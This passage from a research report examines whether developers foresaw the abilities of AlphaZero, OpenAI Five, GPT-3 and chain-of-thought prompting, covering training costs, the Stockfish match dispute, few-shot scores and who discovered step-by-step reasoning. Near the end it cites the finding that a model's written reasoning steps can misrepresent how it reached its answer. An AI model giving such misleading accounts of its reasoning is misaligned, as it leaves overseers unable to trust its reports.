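$$5{,}000 \times 4 = 20{,}000 \text{ chip-hours},$$

or about 2.3 years of work for a single chip. Another 64 newer chips adjusted the network at the same time. The full nine-hour chess run comes to 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years. The full Go run of the 2018 paper lasted 13 days. If all 5,000 chips worked throughout, it took 1.56 million chip-hours, or 178 years.

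The times also exclude the work the team did before training. They had tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings with an automatic search and reused those settings for AlphaZero. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the four-hour figure "highly misleading" in comments that Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. He was right that it understates the resources involved. But it accurately describes how long the team had to wait, which matters for developer surprise because a system that learns this quickly can go from random to superhuman play overnight.

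The Go results show that training time alone is not very informative. In the 2018 run, AlphaZero overtook the Lee version of AlphaGo in fewer than half as many steps as in the earlier run, but took almost four times as long. The team chose how many chips to use and how much computing to spend on each game, so the training time depended partly on those choices. With 500 chips, the same chess training would have taken roughly 40 hours.

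AlphaZero also needed far more games than a human grandmaster to learn chess, but it could play thousands at once. It played 44 million games in nine hours, so it had probably played about 20 million when it passed Stockfish. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000. AlphaGo Zero also played many games at once. At 0.4 seconds a move and, say, 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million games would have taken about 12 years to play one at a time.

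### A repeatable curve

In the interview with Communications of the ACM, Silver said the algorithm followed the same course each time the team reran it from new random weights. The team had collected 100 positions that caused delusions, the misreadings of the board that had troubled AlphaGo. AlphaZero learned to judge all of them correctly, in roughly the same order on each run. In the Science paper, Silver and colleagues also report similar performance in every independent run.

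In the small Pythia language models described in the first section, when an ability appeared depended on the random starting weights. The AlphaZero runs suggest that chance had little influence on the overall learning curve for this algorithm and these games. The speed of learning could therefore surprise the team once, but after that they could use the record to predict the next run. The change in the Go figures shows that such predictions hold only for similar settings.

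The team again went beyond the range of its earlier results with MuZero, a successor that has to learn a model of the rules for itself. Silver said it was "kind of amazing" that MuZero reached superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi just as quickly. He gave no earlier forecast, so this is weak evidence of what he had expected. He also said he had been surprised by how other people used AlphaZero's general method, for example to plan chemical syntheses.

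### Was the Stockfish match fair?

The claim that AlphaZero had become stronger than Stockfish was disputed. In the preprint's 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Grandmasters at a tournament in London told Doggers that they were amazed or shocked, but Hikaru Nakamura gave the result little weight because he thought AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on the equivalent of his laptop. He was wrong about AlphaZero's hardware. The 5,000 chips generated training games, and AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with four TPUs.

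Romstad's objections were more precise. Each side had exactly one minute per move, but Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into having it decide when to spend extra time. The version was a year old, and it ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested and far too little memory for storing analysed positions with that many threads. Romstad believed that a match under more normal conditions would have had many more draws. The Register's *Checkmate* also reported a criticism from José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, that the team had published only ten of the chess games, all AlphaZero wins. DeepMind declined to comment because the paper was going through peer review.

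The Science paper addressed most of these objections with a match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. According to ChessBase, Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one, and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish, and it beat the version from the main match while using only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to chess.com's report, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White when it had a strong opening book, a stored library of good first moves, but still lost that match.

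Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. If we count a draw as half a win, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57%, and its advantage from about 100 Elo points to about 50. ChessBase described the two results as roughly the same, which seems to understate the drop. Even so, the larger match makes it very unlikely that Stockfish would have won under fair conditions, a possibility that chess24 said the critics had implied.

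The four-hour figure depends on games played at a fixed one second per move, so Romstad's point about managing time applies to it too. But the network that won the 1,000-game match had trained for only nine hours, so AlphaZero must have overtaken Stockfish within that time even under conditions that suited Stockfish. The dispute therefore affects the estimate of how much stronger AlphaZero was much more than the estimate of how fast it learned.

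### Misjudging self-play in backgammon and Dota 2

Researchers had underestimated self-play before DeepMind's team did. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, the training program adjusted the network's estimate of the outcome from the previous position toward its estimate from the new one. At the end of the game, it adjusted the estimate toward the actual result. Tesauro's previous program had learned from experts' moves. In 1995 he wrote that it was surprising how much TD-Gammon learned starting from random weights and a bare description of the board. After he added hand-designed features and let it play more games, it came close to the level of the best human players.

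TD-Gammon was good evidence that self-play could work, but a poor guide to where it would work next. Self-play took a long time to master other games. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, published in 1995, used a related method and 175 hand-designed features, and it won only 13% of its games against the program GnuChess. One common explanation is that the dice in backgammon force a program to see many different positions, while a chess program playing against itself can keep repeating the same kind of game.

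In June 2018 OpenAI introduced OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each network makes around 20,000 moves, compared with perhaps 200 in a game of Go. The developers wrote that they, like most researchers in the field, had believed such long games would need fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system chooses broad goals and then works out the small steps. But an existing algorithm was enough when they ran it at very large scale, with about 180 years of play per day. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions.

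The OpenAI team published this account together with their results, but it is better evidence of surprise than the word "surprisingly" alone, because the developers named the method they had thought necessary and included themselves among those who had been wrong. They had underestimated how much a method they already had would improve with more computation.

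## GPT-3: few-shot learning and unplanned programming ability

While one OpenAI team was scaling up an existing method to play Dota 2, another was scaling up language models. In May 2020 it published GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning, and it could write simple computer programs. Nobody had trained it specifically to do either. Its developers had good reasons to expect the few-shot learning, but there is much less evidence that they expected the programming.

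### Learning from the prompt

In 2020 the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning. Developers collected thousands or even hundreds of thousands of solved examples and used them to adjust the weights of a pretrained model. In few-shot learning the weights stay the same. The user puts some solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 on puzzles like this one:

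```
lyinevitab = inevitably
owwind = window
engard = garden
letab =
```

Each scrambled word begins with the letters that belong at its end. A model that has picked up the pattern gives "table" the highest probability and writes it next. GPT-3 solved 37.9% of these puzzles with 100 examples in the prompt (few-shot), 21.7% with one example (one-shot), and 3.7% with only a written instruction (zero-shot).

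In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $x$ for a new problem and $y$ for a possible answer. Fine-tuning replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, and the model then answers according to $P_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$. Few-shot learning keeps $\theta$ and uses

$$P_{\theta}(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x),$$

where the pairs $x_i, y_i$ are $K$ solved examples. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. It kept nothing from one prompt to the next.

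GPT-3 needed far fewer task examples than BERT-Large, a much smaller Google model, to reach a similar score on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples in each prompt, while BERT-Large scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system still scored much higher, at 89.0.

### From the sentiment neuron to GPT-2

OpenAI has been interested in skills that arise from predicting text since at least 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They wanted to know whether this would teach it to represent sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable, and wrote that the answer was not clear in advance. They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked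 sentiment. A classifier that used only this unit judged 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for one that used all the units. The network wrote favourable reviews when they fixed the unit at a positive value, and mostly unfavourable ones when they fixed it at a negative value.

The team that found this "sentiment neuron" was looking for sentiment and had chosen product reviews because they contain so much of it. But the team had not predicted that the network would encode nearly all its information about sentiment in one number. Radford and Sutskever later worked on GPT-3.

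GPT-2 followed in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3. In the title of the GPT-2 paper, OpenAI called language models "unsupervised multitask learners", so the company already thought predicting text could teach a model many tasks. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, but only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

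GPT-2 could also translate a little between French and English, as Brown and colleagues recount, even though its developers had filtered the training text to keep only English. About 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000, got through the filter.

One of the developers described a similar result in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. The team gave a model five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence in English, and the model translated it. The developer said this was "crazy to us, even though the translation was terrible". Some people saw only a bot that translated badly, but the developer's team thought it would keep improving as they scaled it up. The developer gave this interview well after language models had succeeded, when it would be easy to exaggerate the team's early optimism. The surprise is more believable because the developer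 admits that the translation was poor. If the account is right, few-shot learning surprised OpenAI before GPT-3 existed.

### Was few-shot learning a hypothesis or an accident?

Four months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded from fitted scaling laws that the best use of a fixed computing budget was to train a very large model on relatively little data and stop well before the loss levelled off. All ten also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and the GPT-3 team followed this approach, training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. The choice shows that the team expected this approach to lower the loss, but a lower loss does not by itself guarantee that a model will learn from examples in its prompt.

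Brown and colleagues argued that a language model's loss correlates with its performance on many tasks, and that learning from a prompt depends on having absorbed many skills. They therefore considered it "plausible" that this ability would also improve strongly with scale, and wrote that they trained GPT-3 to test this hypothesis.

The GPT-3 team wrote this after seeing the results, and researchers sometimes present a finding as a hypothesis they had all along. The experiment's design makes that less likely here. The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, as one would to measure the effect of size. They also committed a lot of money to the largest model. When they discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, they could not afford to train it again, so they checked how much the overlap had affected the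 scores and found a negligible effect on most tests.

Other researchers doubted that more scale would help much. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a recent doubling of model size had gained only 1.5 percentage points, and one group had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% without any examples, and to 86.4% with them. OpenAI's team was more optimistic about scale, but even after these results it wrote that scaling up text prediction alone was likely to hit limits.

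GPT-3's training loss rewarded only the prediction of the next token, and the team added nothing to encourage learning from examples. Few-shot learning therefore arose, as the essayist Gwern wrote, even though GPT was not designed for it in any way. But OpenAI's researchers had seen a weak form of it before they trained GPT-3 and had reasons to think it would grow, so its existence was not unexpected. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how much it would grow, so the size of the effect, which Brown and colleagues describe as dramatic, may still have surprised them.

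Participants in the GPT-3 workshop found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Those who said so are anonymous, so their remark can't count as evidence that GPT-3's developers were surprised.

### Which scores the smaller models predicted

GPT-3's results by model size suggest where surprise was most likely. The table gives scores for four of the eight models. Addition and LAMBADA scores are percentages of correct answers. Translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones.

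| Task | Setting | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | zero-shot | 0.9 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| | one-shot | 4.0 | 19.6 | 73.0 | 99.6 |
| | few-shot | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | zero-shot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 34.2 |
| | one-shot | 0.3 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 65.5 |
| | few-shot | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 3.1 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 21.2 |
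| | one-shot | 26.3 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 33.7 |
| | few-shot | 31.1 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| LAMBADA | zero-shot | 63.6 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| | one-shot | 58.3 | 65.4 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| | few-shot | 57.0 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |

Suppose someone had seen only the three smaller models and wanted to predict the largest. Few-shot translation from French rose by 5.5 points when the model grew tenfold, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The next step was about 13.5-fold, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts

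$$36.6 + 5.5 \times \log_{10}(13.5) \approx 42.8.$$

The actual score was 39.2, so the forecast would have been slightly too high. For few-shot three-digit addition, the same method predicts about 17%, but GPT-3 scored 80%. A forecaster might instead have noticed that the addition score grew about 15-fold over the previous tenfold increase in model size, a rate that would take the next score past 100%. The smaller models' results were therefore consistent with anything from a poor score to a perfect one.

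The probability a model gives to the right answer may have been a better warning sign. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research and later co-founded Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that for addition this probability climbs from perhaps one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts answering correctly. A developer who tracked it might have predicted that the model would learn to add, but would have had to think of testing addition first.

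The table also shows that more examples did not always help. The 13-billion-parameter model did better at both kinds of addition with one example than with 50. On LAMBADA, a single example made all four models worse, perhaps because they needed several to recognise the format. In general, though, larger models gained more from examples. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, slightly smaller than GPT-2, could hardly translate without examples but did fairly well with few-shot prompts. Anyone who tested a model of that size this way would have known that few-shot learning worked.

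To check whether GPT-3 did well at addition by remembering sums from the web, the team searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in its test and found only 17. GPT-3 also sometimes failed to carry a one, an error typical of someone who is calculating. It got about a quarter of four-digit sums right and fewer than a tenth of five-digit ones.

GPT-3 also answered 65% of a set of old SAT analogy questions correctly, compared with an average of 57% among college applicants. When about 80 people tried to tell its short news articles from ones written by people, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

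### Where GPT-3 stayed weak

GPT-3 often failed at comparing two pieces of text. It scored 49.4%, about chance, on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and trying several phrasings did not help. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On its third round, GPT-3 scored 40%, while every smaller model stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. On high-school reading questions from the RACE test, GPT-3 scored 47%, compared with 90% for the best fine-tuned system. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 did poorly on such tasks because it processes text only from left to right, while some rival models use the text on both sides of a word.

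GPT-3 could almost never reverse the spelling of a word, solving only 0.44% of those puzzles even with 100 examples. One likely reason is that it receives text as tokens averaging about 0.7 words, not as individual letters. The team also noticed that it had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

These scores measure what GPT-3 did with particular prompts. Some of its apparent weaknesses, especially in reasoning, turned out to depend heavily on how people prompted it.

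Brown and colleagues did not know how much GPT-3 was learning from the prompt and how much it was recognising tasks it had seen in training. A few dozen translated sentences are too few to teach French, so in translation the model must mostly be using the examples to identify which existing skill to apply. Solving the letter puzzles looks more like new learning, since web pages rarely contain them and GPT-3 could hardly solve any without examples. The team thought the balance might vary by task.

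Researchers can still only partly explain how this works. Ordinary text contains many repeated patterns, such as lists, tables and glossaries, so a model that can recognize and continue a pattern will have a lower loss. The 2026 study of the Pythia models described in the first section examined a very simple case, continuing a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. Many researchers consider this copying a building block of few-shot learning. It would help a model recognize that an answer follows each equals sign, but it does not explain how the model works out the answer.

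### Programming without a programming dataset

GPT-3's training mix contained no separate collection of code. About 82% of it came from two sets of web pages, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia (rounded). But web pages contain a lot of code, such as in tutorials and forum answers, and a model that learns to predict web pages will learn to predict that code too.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets and several tasks of their own, but reported no programming test. They would probably have included one if they had expected GPT-3 to be notably good at programming. They knew in May 2020 that language models could help with code, since they listed "code and writing auto-completion" among the beneficial uses, but they apparently did not foresee how well GPT-3 could turn a plain description into a program.

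Users started to discover that GPT-3 could write programs in the summer of 2020, after OpenAI gave some of them access. In July, people posted demonstrations in which it wrote the code for a web page from an ordinary English request. One person asked for a page with a table of the GDP of different nations and a red button. Another described a small app and got working code for React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. A newspaper article preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories, reported that some of GPT-3's skills had "caught even the experts off guard". It listed writing programs among those skills, but "experts" could mean people outside OpenAI.

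OpenAI's own staff were still exploring the model too. In August 2020 Amanda Askell, an author of the GPT-3 paper, gave it two poems by Robert Burns and asked for a third. She liked the result, but in a tweet she asked readers to tell her if they spotted any memorised lines. AIhub, a site about AI research, included the tweet in a round-up.

OpenAI then developed the programming ability deliberately. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that an early investigation found GPT-3 could write simple programs from Python docstrings, the short descriptions programmers attach to functions. OpenAI's researchers considered the ability rudimentary but exciting, because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. They guessed that a specialised model could do much better, so they fine-tuned a GPT model on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their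 work. They named the model Codex, and its descendants powered GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot.

To measure the gain, they wrote a test called HumanEval, in which a model must write a working program from a docstring. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, an open model from another group, solved 11.4%.

That zero contrasts with the excitement of July 2020 because the two kinds of evidence measure different things. Users post their successes, and they can reword a request until it works. A web page with a small mistake in its code may still look right, while a function that gives wrong answers fails the test. GPT-3 could produce useful code for a patient user, but it was not a reliable programmer. Its early attempts mattered mainly because they persuaded OpenAI to build a model that was better at programming.

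### Amodei on Italian, Python and JavaScript

The best-known account of surprise at GPT-3 comes from Amodei's remarks at a conference on generative AI. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a news report of the remarks without naming the publication. According to the report, OpenAI found while training GPT-3 that it could do things the company hadn't anticipated, such as speak Italian and code in Python. After releasing the model, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript.

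Amodei made these remarks after he had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The report mentions Google's recent investment in Anthropic, so he was probably speaking in early 2023, almost three years after GPT-3's release. The passage about Italian, Python and JavaScript is the reporter's paraphrase, so "unanticipated" may not be Amodei's word. The direct quotations are more general. He said that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do, and worried that he could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. The GPT-3 story supported this argument, so he had a reason to tell it in its most striking form.

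Italian is the weakest of his three examples. OpenAI's researchers knew that GPT-2 had learned some French from a tiny amount of text. They deliberately included more languages in GPT-3's training text, where they made up 7% of the words, and tested translation to and from French, German and Romanian. They can hardly have been surprised that GPT-3 knew another European language, though they may not have expected it to speak Italian so well.

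Amodei's account of Python has better support. Writing in 2021, much closer to the event, the Codex researchers independently describe finding that GPT-3 could write simple Python, and they too stress that nobody had trained it to do so. Neither account dates the discovery, and only Amodei's places it during training. Murati (2022), then an OpenAI executive, wrote that some visionary scientists had predicted this level of intricacy from a machine for decades. But she was discussing a poem that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Pablo Neruda, so her essay neither supports nor contradicts Amodei on code.

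The JavaScript story fits the public record, because the web-page demonstrations appeared on Twitter within weeks of the release. They don't rule out that someone at OpenAI had already tried something similar. OpenAI was still limiting access at the time, so if it did learn of the ability from a tweet, far fewer than a million users, trying their own ideas, were enough to discover it.

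## Chain-of-thought prompting: an ability found after release

In the summer of 2020, some GPT-3 users noticed that it did arithmetic much better when they got it to write out its working. Researchers now call the working a chain of thought and the practice of asking for it chain-of-thought prompting. Academic papers on the practice began to appear 18 months after GPT-3, and one found that adding a single sentence to the prompt could roughly quadruple a model's score on some tests.

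### One problem, answered twice

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. The prompt began with a solved problem about tennis balls. When that example gave only the final answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the team added the working to the example (two cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

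An ordinary few-shot prompt contains problems $x_i$ and answers $y_i$. Chain-of-thought prompting inserts the steps $c_i$ between them, so that the model reads

$$x_1, c_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, c_K, y_K, x$$

and continues with steps of its own, followed by an answer.

### Why the working helps

A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, because its input passes once through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer immediately, a five-step problem gets no more computation than a one-step one. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues thought this was at least part of why large models failed at long sums. In *Show Your Work* (2021), they let models write on a "scratchpad" before answering. A model that writes 40 tokens of working goes through its layers about 40 more times before it answers. It can also reread its intermediate results, so it doesn't have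 to hold them all in its internal numbers.

In the toy model in Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ solves an $n$-step problem with probability $p^n$. This is the same arithmetic as the all-or-nothing scoring of sums in the first section. A model that gets 90% of steps right would solve 59% of five-step problems, and one that gets 99% right would solve 95%. Gwern argues that splitting a problem into explicit, easier steps raises $p$, and that a model answering directly might need to be more than ten times larger to improve as much. The formula may also explain why small models gain little from writing steps. At 60% per step, they would solve only 8% of five-step problems.

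GPT-3 didn't write out steps without being asked, even though they help a lot. Gwern guesses this is because people rarely show their working in the text a model learns to imitate, so the model tends to give the answer at once.

Wei and colleagues tested some of these explanations on two Google models. In one test, the models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, then gave the answer. This did no better than answering directly, so extra computation alone does not seem to explain the gain. Putting the working after the answer did not help either, though it should have if the worked examples only helped the models draw on relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with harder ones, perhaps because a complicated word problem is difficult to turn straight into an equation. The models seem to have benefited from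 the content of the steps, and only when they wrote the steps before the answer.

### Who found it, and when

Gwern credits the discovery to people who used GPT-3 in July 2020, either directly or through the game AI Dungeon. GPT-3 usually failed when they asked it to multiply two numbers, but they could get the right answer by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

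The earliest posts with an exact date in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* are two from 17 July 2020, by a user called kleptid. One is about teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another in a loop. The directory also lists threads from the internet forum 4chan, including one in which users got the model to reason by talking to a fictional character called Holo the Wise Wolf. The directory dates these threads only to 2020, so kleptid may not have been first. In 2026 The Atlantic ran an article headlined "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning".

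The AI Dungeon players used a version of GPT-3 that the game's makers had fine-tuned for fantasy role-play. The fine-tuning probably did not teach it multiplication, though it may have made it more likely to continue a long conversation with a character. Gwern says that users with direct access to GPT-3 also found the trick, so the fine-tuning was probably not essential.

These dates give the following lags:

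| Date | Who reported it | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Users of GPT-3 and AI Dungeon | 2 |
| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues | 18 |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | 20 |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | 24 |

The lag is a little longer when measured from the end of training, because OpenAI finished training GPT-3 before it published the paper in May 2020. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) writes that researchers discovered the ability only several months after GPT-3's broad release to the public. He cites the academic papers and mentions the earlier unpublished reports in a footnote. The people who found the ability in July 2020 had early access, so they were ahead of both the researchers and most of the public.

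The idea that models should show their working is older than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues trace it to 2017, when Ling and colleagues trained a model from scratch to write out its reasoning. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked solutions to maths problems. Users discovered that a large enough model could write out its reasoning with no extra training if prompted in the right way.

### Eight worked examples

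Nye's team, most of whom worked at Google, had taught models to use a scratchpad mainly by fine-tuning. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums with every carried digit written out. Above a certain size, the models learned to add numbers of up to eight digits and could partly extend the method to nine and ten digits. Models of the same sizes that were trained without these written steps failed.

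The team also tested a model with 137 billion parameters without fine-tuning it, giving it only a few examples in the prompt. When the examples included working, its score on evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. Its score on predicting the output of short synthetic programs rose from 11% to 26.5%, but only after the team changed how they marked the answers. The model kept using the program's own name for the final value instead of "output", the name the test required, so it would have scored about zero under the original marking scheme. The scratchpad did not always help. When the team fine-tuned a model on only 374 real programming tasks, it predicted the programs' results correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

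Wei and colleagues at Google used only prompts. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for all but one of their maths tests. The most difficult test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. According to OpenAI's summary, a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on questions from it. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 17.9% right when the examples gave only answers, and 56.9% when they included the steps. The best earlier result, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems, while a second model chose among its solutions.

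The improvement did not come from the particular wording of the eight examples. Two other members of the team wrote their own versions of the steps, and the team also tried examples from GSM8K's training set. The scores varied, but all were far higher than with examples that gave only answers.

Model size mattered much more. Wei and colleagues tested models from 350 million to 540 billion parameters and found that writing out steps helped only in models with around 100 billion or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. This is an emergent ability on the definition used in this report, but the threshold is rough because the PaLM models came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion, and the gap between the two largest OpenAI models was similarly wide. Even large models gained little or nothing on problems that needed only one step.

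The team also checked the reasoning of Google's LaMDA model by hand. For 50 problems it got right, the reasoning was sound in 48, and in the other two it had reached the right answer by luck. For 50 it got wrong, the reasoning was almost correct in 23, with a slip such as an arithmetic error or one missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the worked examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. Once the model had written its working, they gave it back with the question and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a number they could mark. For comparison, they asked the same model the same questions without the added sentence.

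The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a simpler set of multi-step word problems. The first two columns are for text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model from the GPT-3 series. The PaLM scores with eight examples come from Wei's team.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K | GSM8K (PaLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
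| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 | 56.9 |

The sentence was worth far more than eight solved problems without working. On both tests it gave text-davinci-002 about four-fifths of the improvement that the worked examples gave:

$$\frac{40.7 - 10.4}{48.7 - 10.4} = 79\%, \qquad \frac{78.7 - 17.7}{93.0 - 17.7} = 81\%.$$

For PaLM on GSM8K, the share was 69%.

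Some of the other gains were partly due to a poor baseline. One test asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. The model scored 12.8% without the sentence, much worse than guessing, and 91.4% with it. But when Kojima's team asked for the final answer with the plainer phrase "The answer is", it scored 53.8% without the sentence and 87.8% with it, so the gain fell from 79 points to 34. The choice of phrase made much less difference to the maths scores.

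On two tests of common sense, the sentence gave no reliable gain. It also made no real difference on the two easiest arithmetic sets.

Someone who tested only direct answers might also have concluded that larger models were hardly getting better at GSM8K problems. PaLM probably had about three times as many parameters as text-davinci-002, but it scored only 2.3 points higher when the eight examples in the prompt showed no working. When the examples included working, it scored 8.2 points higher. This is a crude comparison, because the two models differed in more than size. Wei and colleagues cite 2021 work by Rae and colleagues that had found scale alone was not enough for difficult arithmetic and reasoning.

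### Did the prompt reveal the ability or supply it?

A latent ability is one that a model's weights support but ordinary prompts do not bring out. Kojima's comparison is the best evidence that solving word problems was a latent ability. The weights were identical in both conditions, and the added sentence contains no information about apples, subtraction or how to break a problem into parts, so the model must have learned all of that in training.

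The published numbers don't show that the GPT-3 of May 2020 had the ability to the same degree. Text-davinci-002 was trained further to follow instructions, on data up to June 2021, and Wei's "GPT-3" results also come from these later models. Some of the gain might therefore come from the later training, which could have taught the model how to respond to a request to think step by step. PaLM gained about as much on GSM8K without any training in following instructions, so that training can't be the whole explanation. The July 2020 posts are more direct evidence about the original GPT-3, but they are anecdotes without success rates.

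Some of the early demonstrations fit well with the opposing reading, that the prompt supplies the method and the model only follows it. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Robertson got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, reducing the problem to a smaller version of itself. GPT-3 suggested some of the approach, but only after much questioning. Robertson then used one copy of the model to pick out the first number on the list and another to keep the running total. One commenter warned that people would be most impressed by examples where it was hard to see how much of the work the human was doing. Another commenter pasted in the opening prompt and got a useless reply.

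The opposing reading also fits Nye's experiments with addition, where researchers wrote out the whole procedure 100,000 times. Prompts that spell out a procedure can also be hard to get right. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes designing them as "more like art than science".

For word problems, though, this reading explains at most the last fifth of text-davinci-002's gain, the part that worked examples added beyond the sentence "Let's think step by step." It probably explains less, because the same eight examples were used for many different problems and could not have contained the method for each. I would call long addition with a scratchpad a taught skill and word problems a latent ability. "Let's think step by step" affects what sort of text the model writes, but the model has to find the steps itself.

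Later studies have narrowed the claim. The title of a 2024 paper by Sprague and colleagues states that chain of thought "helps mainly on math and symbolic reasoning", which fits Kojima's results on common sense. The title of another, by Liu and colleagues, states that it can lower performance on tasks where thinking makes people do worse. Bowman notes that the written steps do not reliably match the process the model used to reach its answer and can be systematically misleading. The model's higher scores are still evidence of what it can do. A July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, still described the science of whether AI reasons as "far from settled".

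### Whose surprise was it?

OpenAI knew that GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, but its researchers seem to have missed how much better the model did when it wrote out its working. No dated forecast shows what they expected, so it is possible that they knew and didn't think it worth mentioning. That seems unlikely, because they had the model answer directly in the GPT-3 paper's arithmetic tests and had every reason to report a simple way of raising the scores. Gwern writes that nobody predicted the ability and that people found it by experiment after the model's release.

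OpenAI's later work also suggests, though only weakly, that the company did not know how well prompting would work. In 2021 it fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on maths solutions and got 33% on GSM8K. Kojima's team got 40.7% from text-davinci-002 by adding one sentence to the prompt. The evidence is weak because the two models were different and OpenAI may simply have wanted to study fine-tuning.

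At Google, Nye and colleagues wrote that "surprisingly" their models could do complex calculations when asked to work step by step. An omission by Wei and colleagues is better evidence of what researchers expected. Kojima and colleagues point out that Wei's team did not report how the models did without any examples, because researchers took it for granted that such hard problems needed them. Wei's team was studying chains of thought but apparently did not think to try asking for one in a single sentence.

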